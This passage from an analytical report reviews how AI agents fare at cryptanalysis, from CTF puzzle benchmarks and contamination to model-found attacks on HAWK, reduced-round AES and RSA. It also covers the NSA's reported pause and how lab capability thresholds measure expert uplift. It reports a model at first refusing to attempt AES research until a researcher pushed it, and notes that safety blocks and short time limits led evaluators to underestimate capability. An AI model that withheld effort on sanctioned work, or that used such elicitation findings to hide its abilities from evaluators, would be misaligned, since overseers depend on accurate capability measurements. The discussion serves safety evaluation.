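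*Do Agent Architectures Matter for Crypto CTFs?* (Voet, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested GPT-5.2 on 74 capture-the-flag cryptography puzzles, using several agent designs. The model had no internet access and was limited to thirty minutes and thirty steps per puzzle. In the simplest design, it read the files, wrote one program and ran it once, solving 22 puzzles (30 per cent). In the best design, it could also see the result, correct the program and try again, and it solved 26 (35 per cent). Three more elaborate designs, which added planning or a search through alternatives, scored in between.

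The difference of four puzzles could be luck, since each was run only once. It is also surprisingly small. Voet attributes about 64 per cent of the simplest design's errors to programming faults, such as calling a function that doesn't exist, and a model that can read the error message should be able to fix most of those. If so, many of the repaired programs must still have failed, either because time ran out or because the method was wrong, which the earlier crashes would have hidden.

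The single attempt even had the best score, 44 per cent, in the category Voet labels "Classic". If the label refers to classical ciphers, repeated attempts did not help on the puzzles closest to the historical cases. But the category is small, and its puzzles were short enough for one program to solve, while MVUEH took ten hours and many abandoned approaches.

The thesis tests whether the model benefits from seeing the results of running a program and revising. It doesn't compare a model with code to a model without it, since even the simplest design ran a program.

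Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) report higher scores in *KryptoPilot*, under more generous conditions. Their agent used GPT-5.1 for hard steps and a cheaper model for routine ones, and it could search the web for research papers. It solved all 18 puzzles in an easy collection and 29 of 52 (56 per cent) in a harder one, where an earlier agent by another group had solved 21. On the harder collection, their agent solved 31 when several copies of the model worked in parallel and 26 without the research component.

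Liu and colleagues also entered the agent in six live competitions in 2025, where it solved 26 of 33 cryptography puzzles. It solved every puzzle in four of the contests, 4 of 7 in another and 2 of 6 in the hardest. It solved several puzzles before any other entrant.

A fair amount of human expertise went into these results. The agent's instructions set out a five-stage procedure for solving a puzzle, recommend particular software libraries and list 18 code collections to draw on, so someone had to know which ones were good. By Weierud's account, Leffen's opening request to GPT-6 Astra contained no such guidance, so the two are different tests of how much a model can do for an untrained person.

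### Knowing the method and writing the program

A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues gives more direct evidence about which part of the work is hard. They chose nine difficult puzzles, each of which depended on a technique from a published paper, and gave them to GPT-5.1 in a single prompt. The model received either the puzzle alone, the puzzle with the paper's abstract, or the puzzle with the whole paper.

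The model's reasoning was correct for two of the nine puzzles with the puzzle alone, four with the abstract, and all nine with the full paper. The code improved more slowly. Another language model compared each program with a working solution, and the average rating rose from 9 per cent with the puzzle alone to about 50 per cent with the full paper. The two lowest-rated puzzles scored 15 per cent or less, even though the reasoning was correct.

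A model can have the right approach and still fail to write a program that carries it out. Liu and colleagues noticed that the model tended to write complicated algorithms from scratch when it could have reused tested ones, and introduced small errors in the process. In one case, the model reasoned correctly without help but incorrectly after reading the abstract.

The experiment overstates how easily a model would find the right method, because the researchers picked the right paper for it. Finding that paper among thousands is part of the work, just as finding the neighbouring message with Rosenow in it was part of solving MVUEH. But GPT-5.1 had only one attempt at each program, and an agent that could run its code and test it on a solved example would presumably have corrected some of the mistakes.

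### Contamination

A test score can also be too high. If a puzzle or its solution was in the training data, a model may reproduce the answer without solving the puzzle. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to rule out because developers seldom publish their training data.

Liu and colleagues took their 52 harder puzzles from contests held between 2017 and 2023, and contestants often publish solutions afterwards. They removed direct solutions from the agent's web searches and kept the names of contests and puzzles out of its queries. This prevented the agent from looking up answers during the test, but GPT-5.1 may already have learned some of them in training. The live competitions are better evidence because their puzzles were new. The agent did better on these than on the old ones, 79 per cent against 56, so memorised solutions probably don't explain its success, though the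 two sets may differ in difficulty.

Familiar plaintexts can inflate scores too. In the test by Maskey and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini deciphered 31 per cent of famous quotations exactly but only 8 per cent of social media posts. A model that deciphers "To be or not" can finish the line from memory. Quotations also tend to be short, which may account for part of the gap.

Maskey and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by including passages of Shakespeare, on the grounds that models had not been trained on them. But the models must have been, since Shakespeare's works are all over the internet. Even so, Claude scored nine points lower on Shakespeare than on ordinary texts, and GPT-4o scored sixteen points lower, so memory evidently didn't help much with those passages. A bias toward modern English may have lowered the scores more than memory raised them.

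Test materials sometimes give away the answer. When Ibrahim and Salama let their agent see the original file names, which included the name of the cipher, its score rose from 41 to 93 per cent. That increase doesn't show skill at codebreaking, but less careful researchers might have reported only the higher score.

One way to avoid contamination is to test models on material that has never been online. In *A Case Study*, Walker (2026) used a novel sold only in print, with more than sixty hidden messages and devices in it, and reports a marked improvement with GPT-5.6. The study is a working paper posted on a forum and covers a single book, so its design is more valuable than its result. Another way is to ask models for something nobody knows yet. In CryptanalysisBench, a test on modern cryptography covered in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026),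 models found attacks that the test's makers believed to be new.

Unsolved historical ciphers have the same advantage. GPT-6 Astra could not have memorised the plaintext of MVUEH, because no one had published it. The case reports are therefore stronger evidence against memorisation than most benchmarks, whatever their other weaknesses. But each message has this advantage only until its solution is published. The MVUEH solution is now online, and the training data of models trained after September 2026 may include it.

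### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests one model on the same classical ciphers both with and without code. Li and colleagues and Maskey and colleagues tested models only without code, the Delft thesis tested them only with code, and the agent in the modern-cipher test may have used a different model. The studies therefore can't show how much of the progress since 2024 comes from better models and how much from letting models run code.

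Such a test would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could encipher a few hundred unpublished texts with random keys, using Enigma, ADFGVX, Playfair and several other classical ciphers. Some texts should be long and clean, and others should be short and contain copying errors, since messages like these are the ones that remain unsolved in practice. The same model would then attempt every message under three conditions: reasoning alone, writing and running its own programs, and using ready-made solvers already tested by experts. Each run would have the same time and spending limits, and the results would include every run.

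The third condition separates choosing a method from writing software. An agent with a good Enigma solver still has to recognise that the message is Enigma, pick a likely crib and notice when a result is nonsense. If it solved many more messages with the ready-made solvers than with its own programs, its programming would be limiting its results. If the scores were similar, its programming would be good enough, and any remaining failures would come from poor choices or from messages that nobody could solve.

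The answer would also help interpret the September cases. GPT-6 Astra wrote a new simulator and a new bombe for MVUEH, although free versions of both existed. If an agent does just as well with downloaded software, writing new programs was impressive but unnecessary, and the useful contribution was choosing the message and trying Rosenow.

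## Laboratory studies on modern cryptography: reported results and costs

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, with its shortest key length. Enigma had about 4.1 × 10²¹, counting the right-hand ring setting. A computer that could try every Enigma key in thirteen years would need about a billion billion years to try every 128-bit AES key at the same rate.

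Guessing part of the plaintext doesn't help break a modern cipher either. The letters ROSENOWROSENOW were enough to break MVUEH, but cryptographers trust a modern cipher only if it keeps its key secret from an attacker who can choose any text and see its encrypted form. Progress against such a cipher therefore takes a mathematical idea that earlier researchers missed. If agents can supply such ideas, they lower the effort of codebreaking for more than old puzzles that nobody had time for.

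Cryptographers measure progress by the number of operations an attack needs, usually written as a power of two. An attack that needs 2⁹⁰ operations instead of 2¹⁰⁰ is about a thousand times faster. That improvement would make a good research paper, but 2⁹⁰ operations are still too many for anyone to carry out.

### A benchmark of 191 schemes

In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), Fluri, Shafran and colleagues gave five models 191 cryptographic schemes to attack. Most had lost one of four competitions that NIST, the US standards agency, held to choose new standards. The schemes included ciphers, digital signatures (which prove who sent a message) and hash functions (which reduce a file to a short fingerprint). Their weaknesses were real mistakes by professional designers, unlike the weaknesses planted in contest puzzles.

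The agent received a scheme's source code and had to write a program that, for example, recovered a secret key or forged a message. A separate program held the secrets and tested each submission against new ones, so nobody had to judge whether an answer looked plausible. Each model attempted every task twice, and a task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded.

| Model | Schemes with a known practical attack: broken, out of 49 | Other schemes: broken at full strength | Other schemes: broken in any version, out of 142 |
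|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 8.9% | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 7.4% | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 6.7% | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 5.9% | 37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 4.4% | 24 |

The scores in the first column are high, but the models may have remembered the published attacks. The Korean signature scheme AIMer, one of the 49 schemes, offers a partial check because researchers published the attack on it in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Fluri and colleagues tried six models on AIMer, and four recovered the secret in at least one version of the task. No model succeeded in the two hardest versions or reproduced the better of the two published methods.

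Memory is a less likely explanation for the other 142 schemes, because almost none of them had a published attack fast enough to run. The five models together broke fourteen of these at full strength. Ten of the breaks exploited programming mistakes in the sample code, and two exploited gaps in the specification. Only the remaining two, against SpoC and KINDI, exploited flaws in the design itself, which Fluri and colleagues believe were previously unknown. All fourteen schemes had entered NIST competitions and lost, and AES was not among them.

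Two new design flaws in 142 schemes is a low rate, though some schemes may have no flaws. Most of the models' successes were against versions that Fluri and colleagues had deliberately weakened, for instance by shortening the key. Mythos 5 broke 38 schemes by genuine codebreaking at the easiest of three settings, but only about eight at the hardest.

When a model failed on a scheme with a known attack, it had usually identified the right weakness but run out of time before its code worked. Liu and colleagues saw the same gap between reasoning and programming in GPT-5.1. Giving the agent the published paper on a scheme helped less than one might expect. In one case, the paper led the agent to try an attack that needed a lot of computation and miss one that needed much less, which it had found without the paper.

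Three of the benchmark's eight authors work at Anthropic, which made three of the five models. The automatic scoring leaves little room for favouritism, but the connection affected access to the models. Safeguards in GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the tests altogether, and Fluri's team could use Mythos 5 only because of their Anthropic colleagues. An ordinary customer who asked for the same work might have got no results.

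### Two findings by Claude Mythos Preview

The benchmark grew out of a project that Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes in more detail. In July, Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to find better attacks on a signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened form of AES. Anthropic describes these findings as separate from the benchmark, although Schneier on Security credits the benchmark with them.

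HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme, designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most signatures now in use. It had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of a NIST selection process. Mythos Preview roughly halved its effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸.

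No product used HAWK, so nobody's data was at risk. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but reduce the efficiency that was the scheme's main attraction. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK from the NIST process.

The AES result has even less practical effect. AES encrypts a block of data by applying the same scrambling step, called a round, ten times. Researchers often study weaker, reduced-round versions that nobody uses in practice to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the full cipher is as secure as before.

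The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that even the seven-round attack needs 2⁸⁹ operations, and that the attacker must first get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen texts. A target that encrypted a billion billion texts per second would need more than a million years to do this. Green calls the AES result "a small increment in our knowledge" and considers the HAWK result much more meaningful.

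Anthropic also lists preliminary results on other ciphers. Mythos Preview can recover the key of a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer, but the full cipher has 24 rounds. It also has a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of the Serpent cipher. These results make it less likely that the HAWK result was luck, but Anthropic doesn't report how many schemes the model tried and found nothing on.

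Anthropic writes that only a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. The low scores that Li and colleagues reported in 2025 seem to support this. But their models could not run programs, while Mythos Preview had mathematical software and a library of research papers, so some of the apparent progress in that year must come from the tools.

### Time, money and the people involved

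The HAWK run took 60 hours and the AES run about a week, and each result cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's API prices. The HAWK run cost nearly $1,700 an hour because several copies of the model worked at once. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who follows language models closely, merged the two runs when he summarised the work as 60 hours and about $100,000, with people mainly encouraging the model not to give up. The encouragement he quotes comes from the AES run.

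The person who ran the HAWK project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the area of mathematics HAWK is based on. Anthropic describes this person's input as mostly project management, such as advising the model on how to keep track of its ideas. The operator still had some relevant expertise, contrary to what some readers concluded, because a theoretical computer scientist can follow much of a cryptographic argument and notice when it stops making sense. Leffen and Church had no comparable training in codebreaking, as far as anyone has reported.

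The AES researcher's messages required less knowledge. At first the model made no serious attempt at the problem, and its replies described AES as too well studied for anyone to find anything new. The researcher told it to aim higher, then sent only a few short messages over three days. Jaff had similarly encouraged Claude Fable before it solved the Urquhart cipher.

But the AES researcher also chose the target. The model was working on six rounds when the researcher asked why it wasn't attempting seven. It later proposed switching to a different cipher, and the researcher refused. Choosing the target required knowing that an improvement on seven rounds would be worth publishing. With MVUEH, by Weierud's account, the agent chose the target itself. The AES researcher had also built the software that let the model propose and test ideas, although the model later rewrote it.

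Checking the results took far more human work than steering the model. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish on a small version of the scheme, so anyone can test whether it recovers a key. Nobody can run the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The team spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to validate it and write the paper. The model therefore saved expert effort in finding the idea, but checking it took longer because the team lacked a specialist who already had that knowledge.

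Green thinks this will be normal for some time, because models are even better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. A beginner who spent $100,000 on an attack that nobody could run might have no way to tell whether it was real.

Green and Birch disagree about how original the HAWK result is. Birch calls it "genuinely new mathematics". Green writes that it extends well-known tools, which the model applied more thoroughly than anyone had before. Green's view deserves more weight because he works in the field. On his account, the HAWK result is more like those on historical ciphers, where agents did well by combining pieces that other people had already produced. Even so, experts with both the tools and a good reason to look for weaknesses had reviewed HAWK for two years, while the Marmont letter had no comparable scrutiny.

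Green expects AI to make more progress on public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, than on ciphers like AES. Ciphers like AES use many layers of messy scrambling that are hard to untangle. Each public-key system depends on one neat mathematical problem being hard, and he thinks too few people have studied those problems to be certain that no shortcut exists.

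### Work on RSA, with experts in charge

RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, depends on how hard it is to factor a very large number, or split it into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. Larger numbers make safer keys. Most current systems use keys of 2,048 bits or more, and 1,024-bit keys remain mainly in older equipment.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had made attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents worked with cryptographers and found one way to reduce the cost of forging signatures and another to reduce the cost of factoring. Keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure.

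This result is more practical than the HAWK and AES findings because some people still rely on 1,024-bit keys. It is weaker evidence that agents reduce the need for experts, because experts guided the work. The agents may have saved those cryptographers a great deal of time, but the result doesn't show what someone without their training could have done.

Software work alone can also reduce the effort. In September, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and factored an 896-bit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 years of processor time, which implies roughly 1,100 processors working at once. The processors would otherwise have been idle, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Claude helped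 with the programming, but few people have that many spare processors.

### The findings of December 2026

In late November, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing the claim. On 2 December, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes a notice in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US codebreaking agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat". But in a joint statement, three agencies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

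Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

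These may be the most important results of the year, but they are weak evidence about effort because neither company has published how long the work took, what it cost, or how much the researchers guided the models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the remaining obstacle may be hardware more than scarce human skill, though this inference rests on a single sentence from unnamed sources.

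The NSA had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further research to a small team working closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. But according to a later Reuters report, relayed in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic had paused since October, Google had almost stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused too. The NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive work of this kind, and limits on what commercial users can do.

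*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against such a slowdown in research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a weakness in a system people use. But she argues that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their statement, even though both had reportedly paused their own research.

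HAWK is a good example for her side. Anthropic told the designers about the weakness in June and published it in July, before anyone depended on the scheme. A flaw in a system already in use is harder to handle, because replacing the system can take years. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories' findings, and a pause would at least leave less to steal.

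How long a pause helps depends on how hard the discoveries are to repeat. If they took a week, $100,000 and an operator from a neighbouring field, as the HAWK result did, any group with a comparable model could soon repeat them. If they took leading cryptographers and computing power that only a few companies own, secrecy could protect existing systems for longer. Outsiders can't tell which is true while the companies keep the details private. Even a few months would help organisations that have barely started replacing their old encryption.

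## What the cases say about capability thresholds and the cost of dangerous tasks

The companies that build these models have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it can help with certain dangerous tasks, such as making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Several thresholds refer to the expertise of the user or of a specialist the model could replace. Carter Church deciphered a Napoleonic letter after learning "very little" about codebreaking, which raises the question of whether such thresholds still measure what the companies intended.

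### How the companies word their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers weapons that already exist, and a model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject as an example of such a background.

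The higher threshold is for novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier". Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team could then use the model to do what would require one of a small number of "world-leading specialists" in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In the footnotes, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and suggests that there are hundreds of these specialists.

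OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches Critical if it can enable "an expert" to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can do the whole job without human intervention once someone connects it to equipment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

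In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to people's resources instead of their skill. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors uplift" and so adding expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift means how much better people do with the model than without it, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. The April 2026 version also added a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe.

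| Threshold | Who uses the model | Point of comparison | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing chemical or biological weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team without a leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | The team's budget, in millions of dollars |
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | A "novice" | The tools of 2021 | Not given |
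| OpenAI, Critical in biology and chemistry | "An expert", or nobody | Not given | Not given |
| Google, weapons uplift | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No generative AI | Not given |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Anthropic itself | Its entire research staff | "Within a factor of 5" |
| Google, automated AI research | Google itself | Any of its AI research teams | "Approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" |

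The companies' capability thresholds specify the cost of success only for AI research, where the companies know what their own staff cost. OpenAI considers cost earlier, when it decides which dangers to track. A danger must be "net new", meaning that existing tools could not produce the outcome at that scale, "by that threat actor, or for that cost".

None of the weapons thresholds includes a success rate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, points out that OpenAI's novice threshold could apply to a model that enables 0.01 per cent of novices or to one that enables all of them. If ten thousand people tried, 0.01 per cent would be one person, and one might be enough for the worst kinds of harm. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is equally vague.

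### Where the wording assumes an expert

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons includes the claim that scarce expertise is currently the main barrier. This is plausible, but expertise has several parts, and a model may supply only some of them. For the Marmont letter, GPT-6 Astra supplied the method and the software, the two things Church lacked.

An agent can remove the barrier to a dangerous task without matching a specialist in every respect, if the specialist is needed mainly to know the literature and write programs. Software and background reading help much less when the task requires hands-on skill or a sense of when an experiment is going wrong. Anthropic's definition covers the whole task, so a model that supplies half of what a specialist contributes does not reach the threshold. But a team that already has the other half could still succeed with such a model.

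Among the codebreaking cases, the $100,000 attack on the signature scheme HAWK most closely matches Anthropic's definition. The team behind it was roughly the kind Anthropic has in mind, well funded and well educated but without a specialist in the relevant mathematics.

The AES result from the same project shows that such a team may still lack the expertise to check an attack. A specialist can both find an attack and tell whether it is right. Claude Mythos Preview replaced the specialist only at finding it, so the team had to train itself to do the checking.

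Leffen and Church had no reported training in codebreaking, but both work in software, so they had at least the basic technical background that OpenAI requires of a novice, and probably more. They could tell whether a program had run properly. Their successes are therefore fair evidence about novices as the policies define them, but poor evidence about people who have never used a command line.

OpenAI had concluded that its models might help novices even before the Enigma message. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. The cipher cases came two months later and matter more for the higher thresholds, which concern whether a model can replace a scarce specialist or work without any person at all.

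OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity doesn't depend on the user's expertise. One of the two ways a model can reach it is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, "given only a high level desired goal". That phrase describes how much a person contributes, and by Weierud's account it also describes Leffen's opening request to GPT-6 Astra. The threshold is still clear when an agent supplies the software and the reading, because the definition already leaves that work to the agent.

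*Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to meet this threshold. Two weeks later, Astra solved MVUEH. The Enigma result looks less surprising because OpenAI had already concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Human input is hard to measure because somebody has to record it. The published accounts of MVUEH still disagree about who thought of trying Rosenow. If a dangerous capability depended on a hint like that, an evaluator with the same incomplete logs couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

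The dates in the table also matter, because an evaluator who compared each new model only with the previous one might find a small improvement every time and miss the large total change. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 or the models of 2023, would show that change. The uplift measured this way also depends on the person. With the tools of 2021, George Lasry could probably have solved the Marmont letter in days, so the agent gave him little uplift on that task. Church might never have solved it with those tools. Under OpenAI's "net new" test, the outcome was not new, but it was new for someone like Church to achieve it, and with the effort he needed.

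### What one success costs

A simple formula connects these questions. If every attempt has the same chance of success and one attempt tells you nothing about the next, then

expected cost per verified success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate.

Dividing the cost of an attempt and its check by the success rate gives the average cost of a verified success, because a rate of 1 in 20 means twenty attempts, on average, for each success. In an invented example where an attempt and its check together cost $60, a verified success costs an average of $1,200 at a success rate of 1 in 20 and $120 at 1 in 2. The price of a single attempt is the same in both cases, so someone who knew only that price could misjudge the cost of a success by a factor of ten.

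Averages can mislead a person with a fixed budget. If a model succeeds in 1 attempt out of 20 on average, twenty attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. Reaching 95 per cent would take 59 attempts and cost $3,540. Still, anyone who can afford to repeat the task and discard the failures can get a success quite reliably, even at this low success rate.

The split of the $60 between the attempt and the check also matters, because cheaper models do little to reduce the cost of a task whose results an expert must judge. If the attempt costs $59 and the check $1, as might be the case when a simulator does the checking, a 90 per cent fall in the price of running the model cuts the cost of a success from $1,200 to $138 at a success rate of 1 in 20. If the attempt costs $10 and an expert charges $50 to check it, the same fall cuts the cost only to $1,020.

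The formula counts only the money spent on a failed attempt, which is accurate for a wrong Enigma key, but failure at other tasks may cost more. If each failure cost a further $1,000 in ruined equipment or lost time, a model that succeeded 1 time in 20 would fail nineteen times for each success, at a total cost of $20,200. A model that succeeded 1 time in 2 would fail once for each success, at a total cost of $1,120. A penalty for failure therefore gives much less protection as models become more reliable.

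The formula has a weakness when people apply it to test scores, because the same score can have different causes. A score of 1 in 20 may mean that the model solves every task about once in twenty tries, or that one task in twenty is easy and the rest are impossible for it. In the second case, repeated tries won't solve the other nineteen. Somebody who will accept any solved task, as Leffen would, can still let the agent look for the easy one, but that doesn't help somebody who needs a particular task done.

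Reports of impressive results almost never include the success rate. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each, and that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company did not report how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it tried a hundred problems at that price and solved only these ten, each solution cost up to $20,000 once the failed attempts are included.

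The cipher reports are even less complete. No cost has been published for Leffen's run, and Jaff gives the number of tokens for the run that solved the Urquhart couplet but not for the months of failed runs before it. Any estimate of the cost per solved historical cipher would currently be a guess.

### Did evaluators overrate expertise?

One reading of the cipher cases is that expertise was always a weaker barrier than evaluators assumed, and that their tests failed to show it. On this view, a policy that takes effect only when a model matches "world-leading specialists" uses the wrong threshold. GPT-6 Astra solved the Marmont letter by applying a standard method for long enough, and did not have to outperform Lasry at everything. Much of what looks like rare skill may be common knowledge that few people have bothered to combine.

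The argument about testing concerns elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and running time an evaluator uses to get a model's best performance. If the AES researcher had given up after the model's first replies instead of encouraging it, the attempt would have been recorded as a failure.

Time limits can hide ability in the same way. Under the thirty-minute limit used in the Delft thesis on competition puzzles, an evaluator testing GPT-6 Astra on MVUEH would very probably have concluded that it could not break Enigma messages.

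The companies acknowledge this problem. In its framework, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Google warns that "other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than its own evaluators do. In its policy's change history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its 2024 evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including best-of-N, in which the evaluator runs a task several times and keeps the best answer. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. But leaving out best-of-N is a large omission when answers are easy to check, as in the invented example, where repeated attempts raised the success rate from 5 per cent to 64 per cent.

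Google makes an exception for AI research. It doesn't expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into using models for AI research than it does, so it can judge that threshold partly by its own progress. With old ciphers, hobbyists rather than the laboratories worked through Tomokiyo's list, and together they probably spent far more time on it than any company would have spent on a codebreaking test. A model's makers may not learn what it can do in such a field until the public has had it for some weeks.

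The policies already ask for more than a quick test, which is a good reply to the complaint about elicitation. OpenAI promises to use the highest settings, the best available tools, and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds. Google also adds tools and computing power. But neither framework sets a minimum running time, and running time seems to have mattered most for MVUEH. The elicitation in these cases was simple. Leffen, by Weierud's account, only set an open goal, and Jaff mostly told his model that the task should be easy. An evaluator could easily do the same, but would have to let the model run overnight.

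Another possible explanation is that newer models are better, since Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded after Jaff's months of failures with other models. But he doesn't think other leading models would necessarily have failed on the Distich, and believes Fable's main strength was noticing how tractable it was. If he is right, some of the earlier failures came from picking the wrong cipher. Nobody has gone back to test the older models on the Distich, and a fair test would now be hard because the solution is online.

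The claim about expertise is harder to dismiss. Church got a specialist's result without a specialist's training, and by most accounts Leffen did too. Evaluators who assumed that nobody could break such ciphers without years of practice would have been wrong. Whether the same assumption is wrong for dangerous tasks depends on how closely those tasks resemble codebreaking.

### Which features of a cipher carry over

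The more cautious reading is that old ciphers suit coding agents unusually well. The sources were public, thanks to people like Weierud and Tomokiyo, and a program could reproduce the cipher perfectly. Checking a proposed solution was usually quick, and a wrong one wasted only computing time. Under these conditions, an agent can be mediocre on any single attempt and still succeed eventually.

Jaff's article supports this reading, although he is enthusiastic about the result. He writes that the model did not perform "some extraordinary feat of cryptanalysis", and that many such problems only needed someone who cared enough to spend hours on them. His instructions also steered the model towards a task that would be easy to check. An attacker does not have that choice if the task they care about is slow and expensive to check.

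Some dangerous tasks share these features much more than others. The table compares the tasks roughly by category, and every column has exceptions.

| Feature | Old ciphers | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sources | Mostly | Often | Partly | Largely |
| Faithful simulator | Yes | Often, a copy of the software | No | Small experiments stand in for large ones |
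| Cheap check | Usually | Usually | No | Seldom, because experiments cost money |
| Failure costs little | Yes | On a copy, but not on a live system | No | Only computing time |

Cyberattacks have the most in common with ciphers, and this is the strongest reason not to be reassured by the cautious reading. Software runs the same way for an attacker as for its owner, so an attacker can test an attack on a copy and see whether it works. OpenAI put Astra at the Critical level in this category, above High. At least one dangerous category therefore has most of the features that made MVUEH easy for an agent.

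Weapons have the least in common with ciphers. A person with an agent may read faster and plan better, but still has to obtain materials and do physical work, and no program can reproduce the whole process. Each failure takes time and money and may attract attention. In the formula, the attempt and the check both have high costs, and every failure adds a penalty. Even a large improvement in background reading might therefore lower the total cost only slightly.

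That conclusion holds only if reading and planning are a small part of the work. For novel weapons, however, Anthropic's policy calls scarce expertise the primary barrier. If that is correct, an agent that supplies expertise could greatly reduce the effort, even though the physical work remains. The cipher cases aren't evidence either way, because they involved no physical work.

### A laboratory trial and an invention test

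A randomized trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Unlike the cipher reports, such a trial includes the people who fail, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the more able people all end up in one group.

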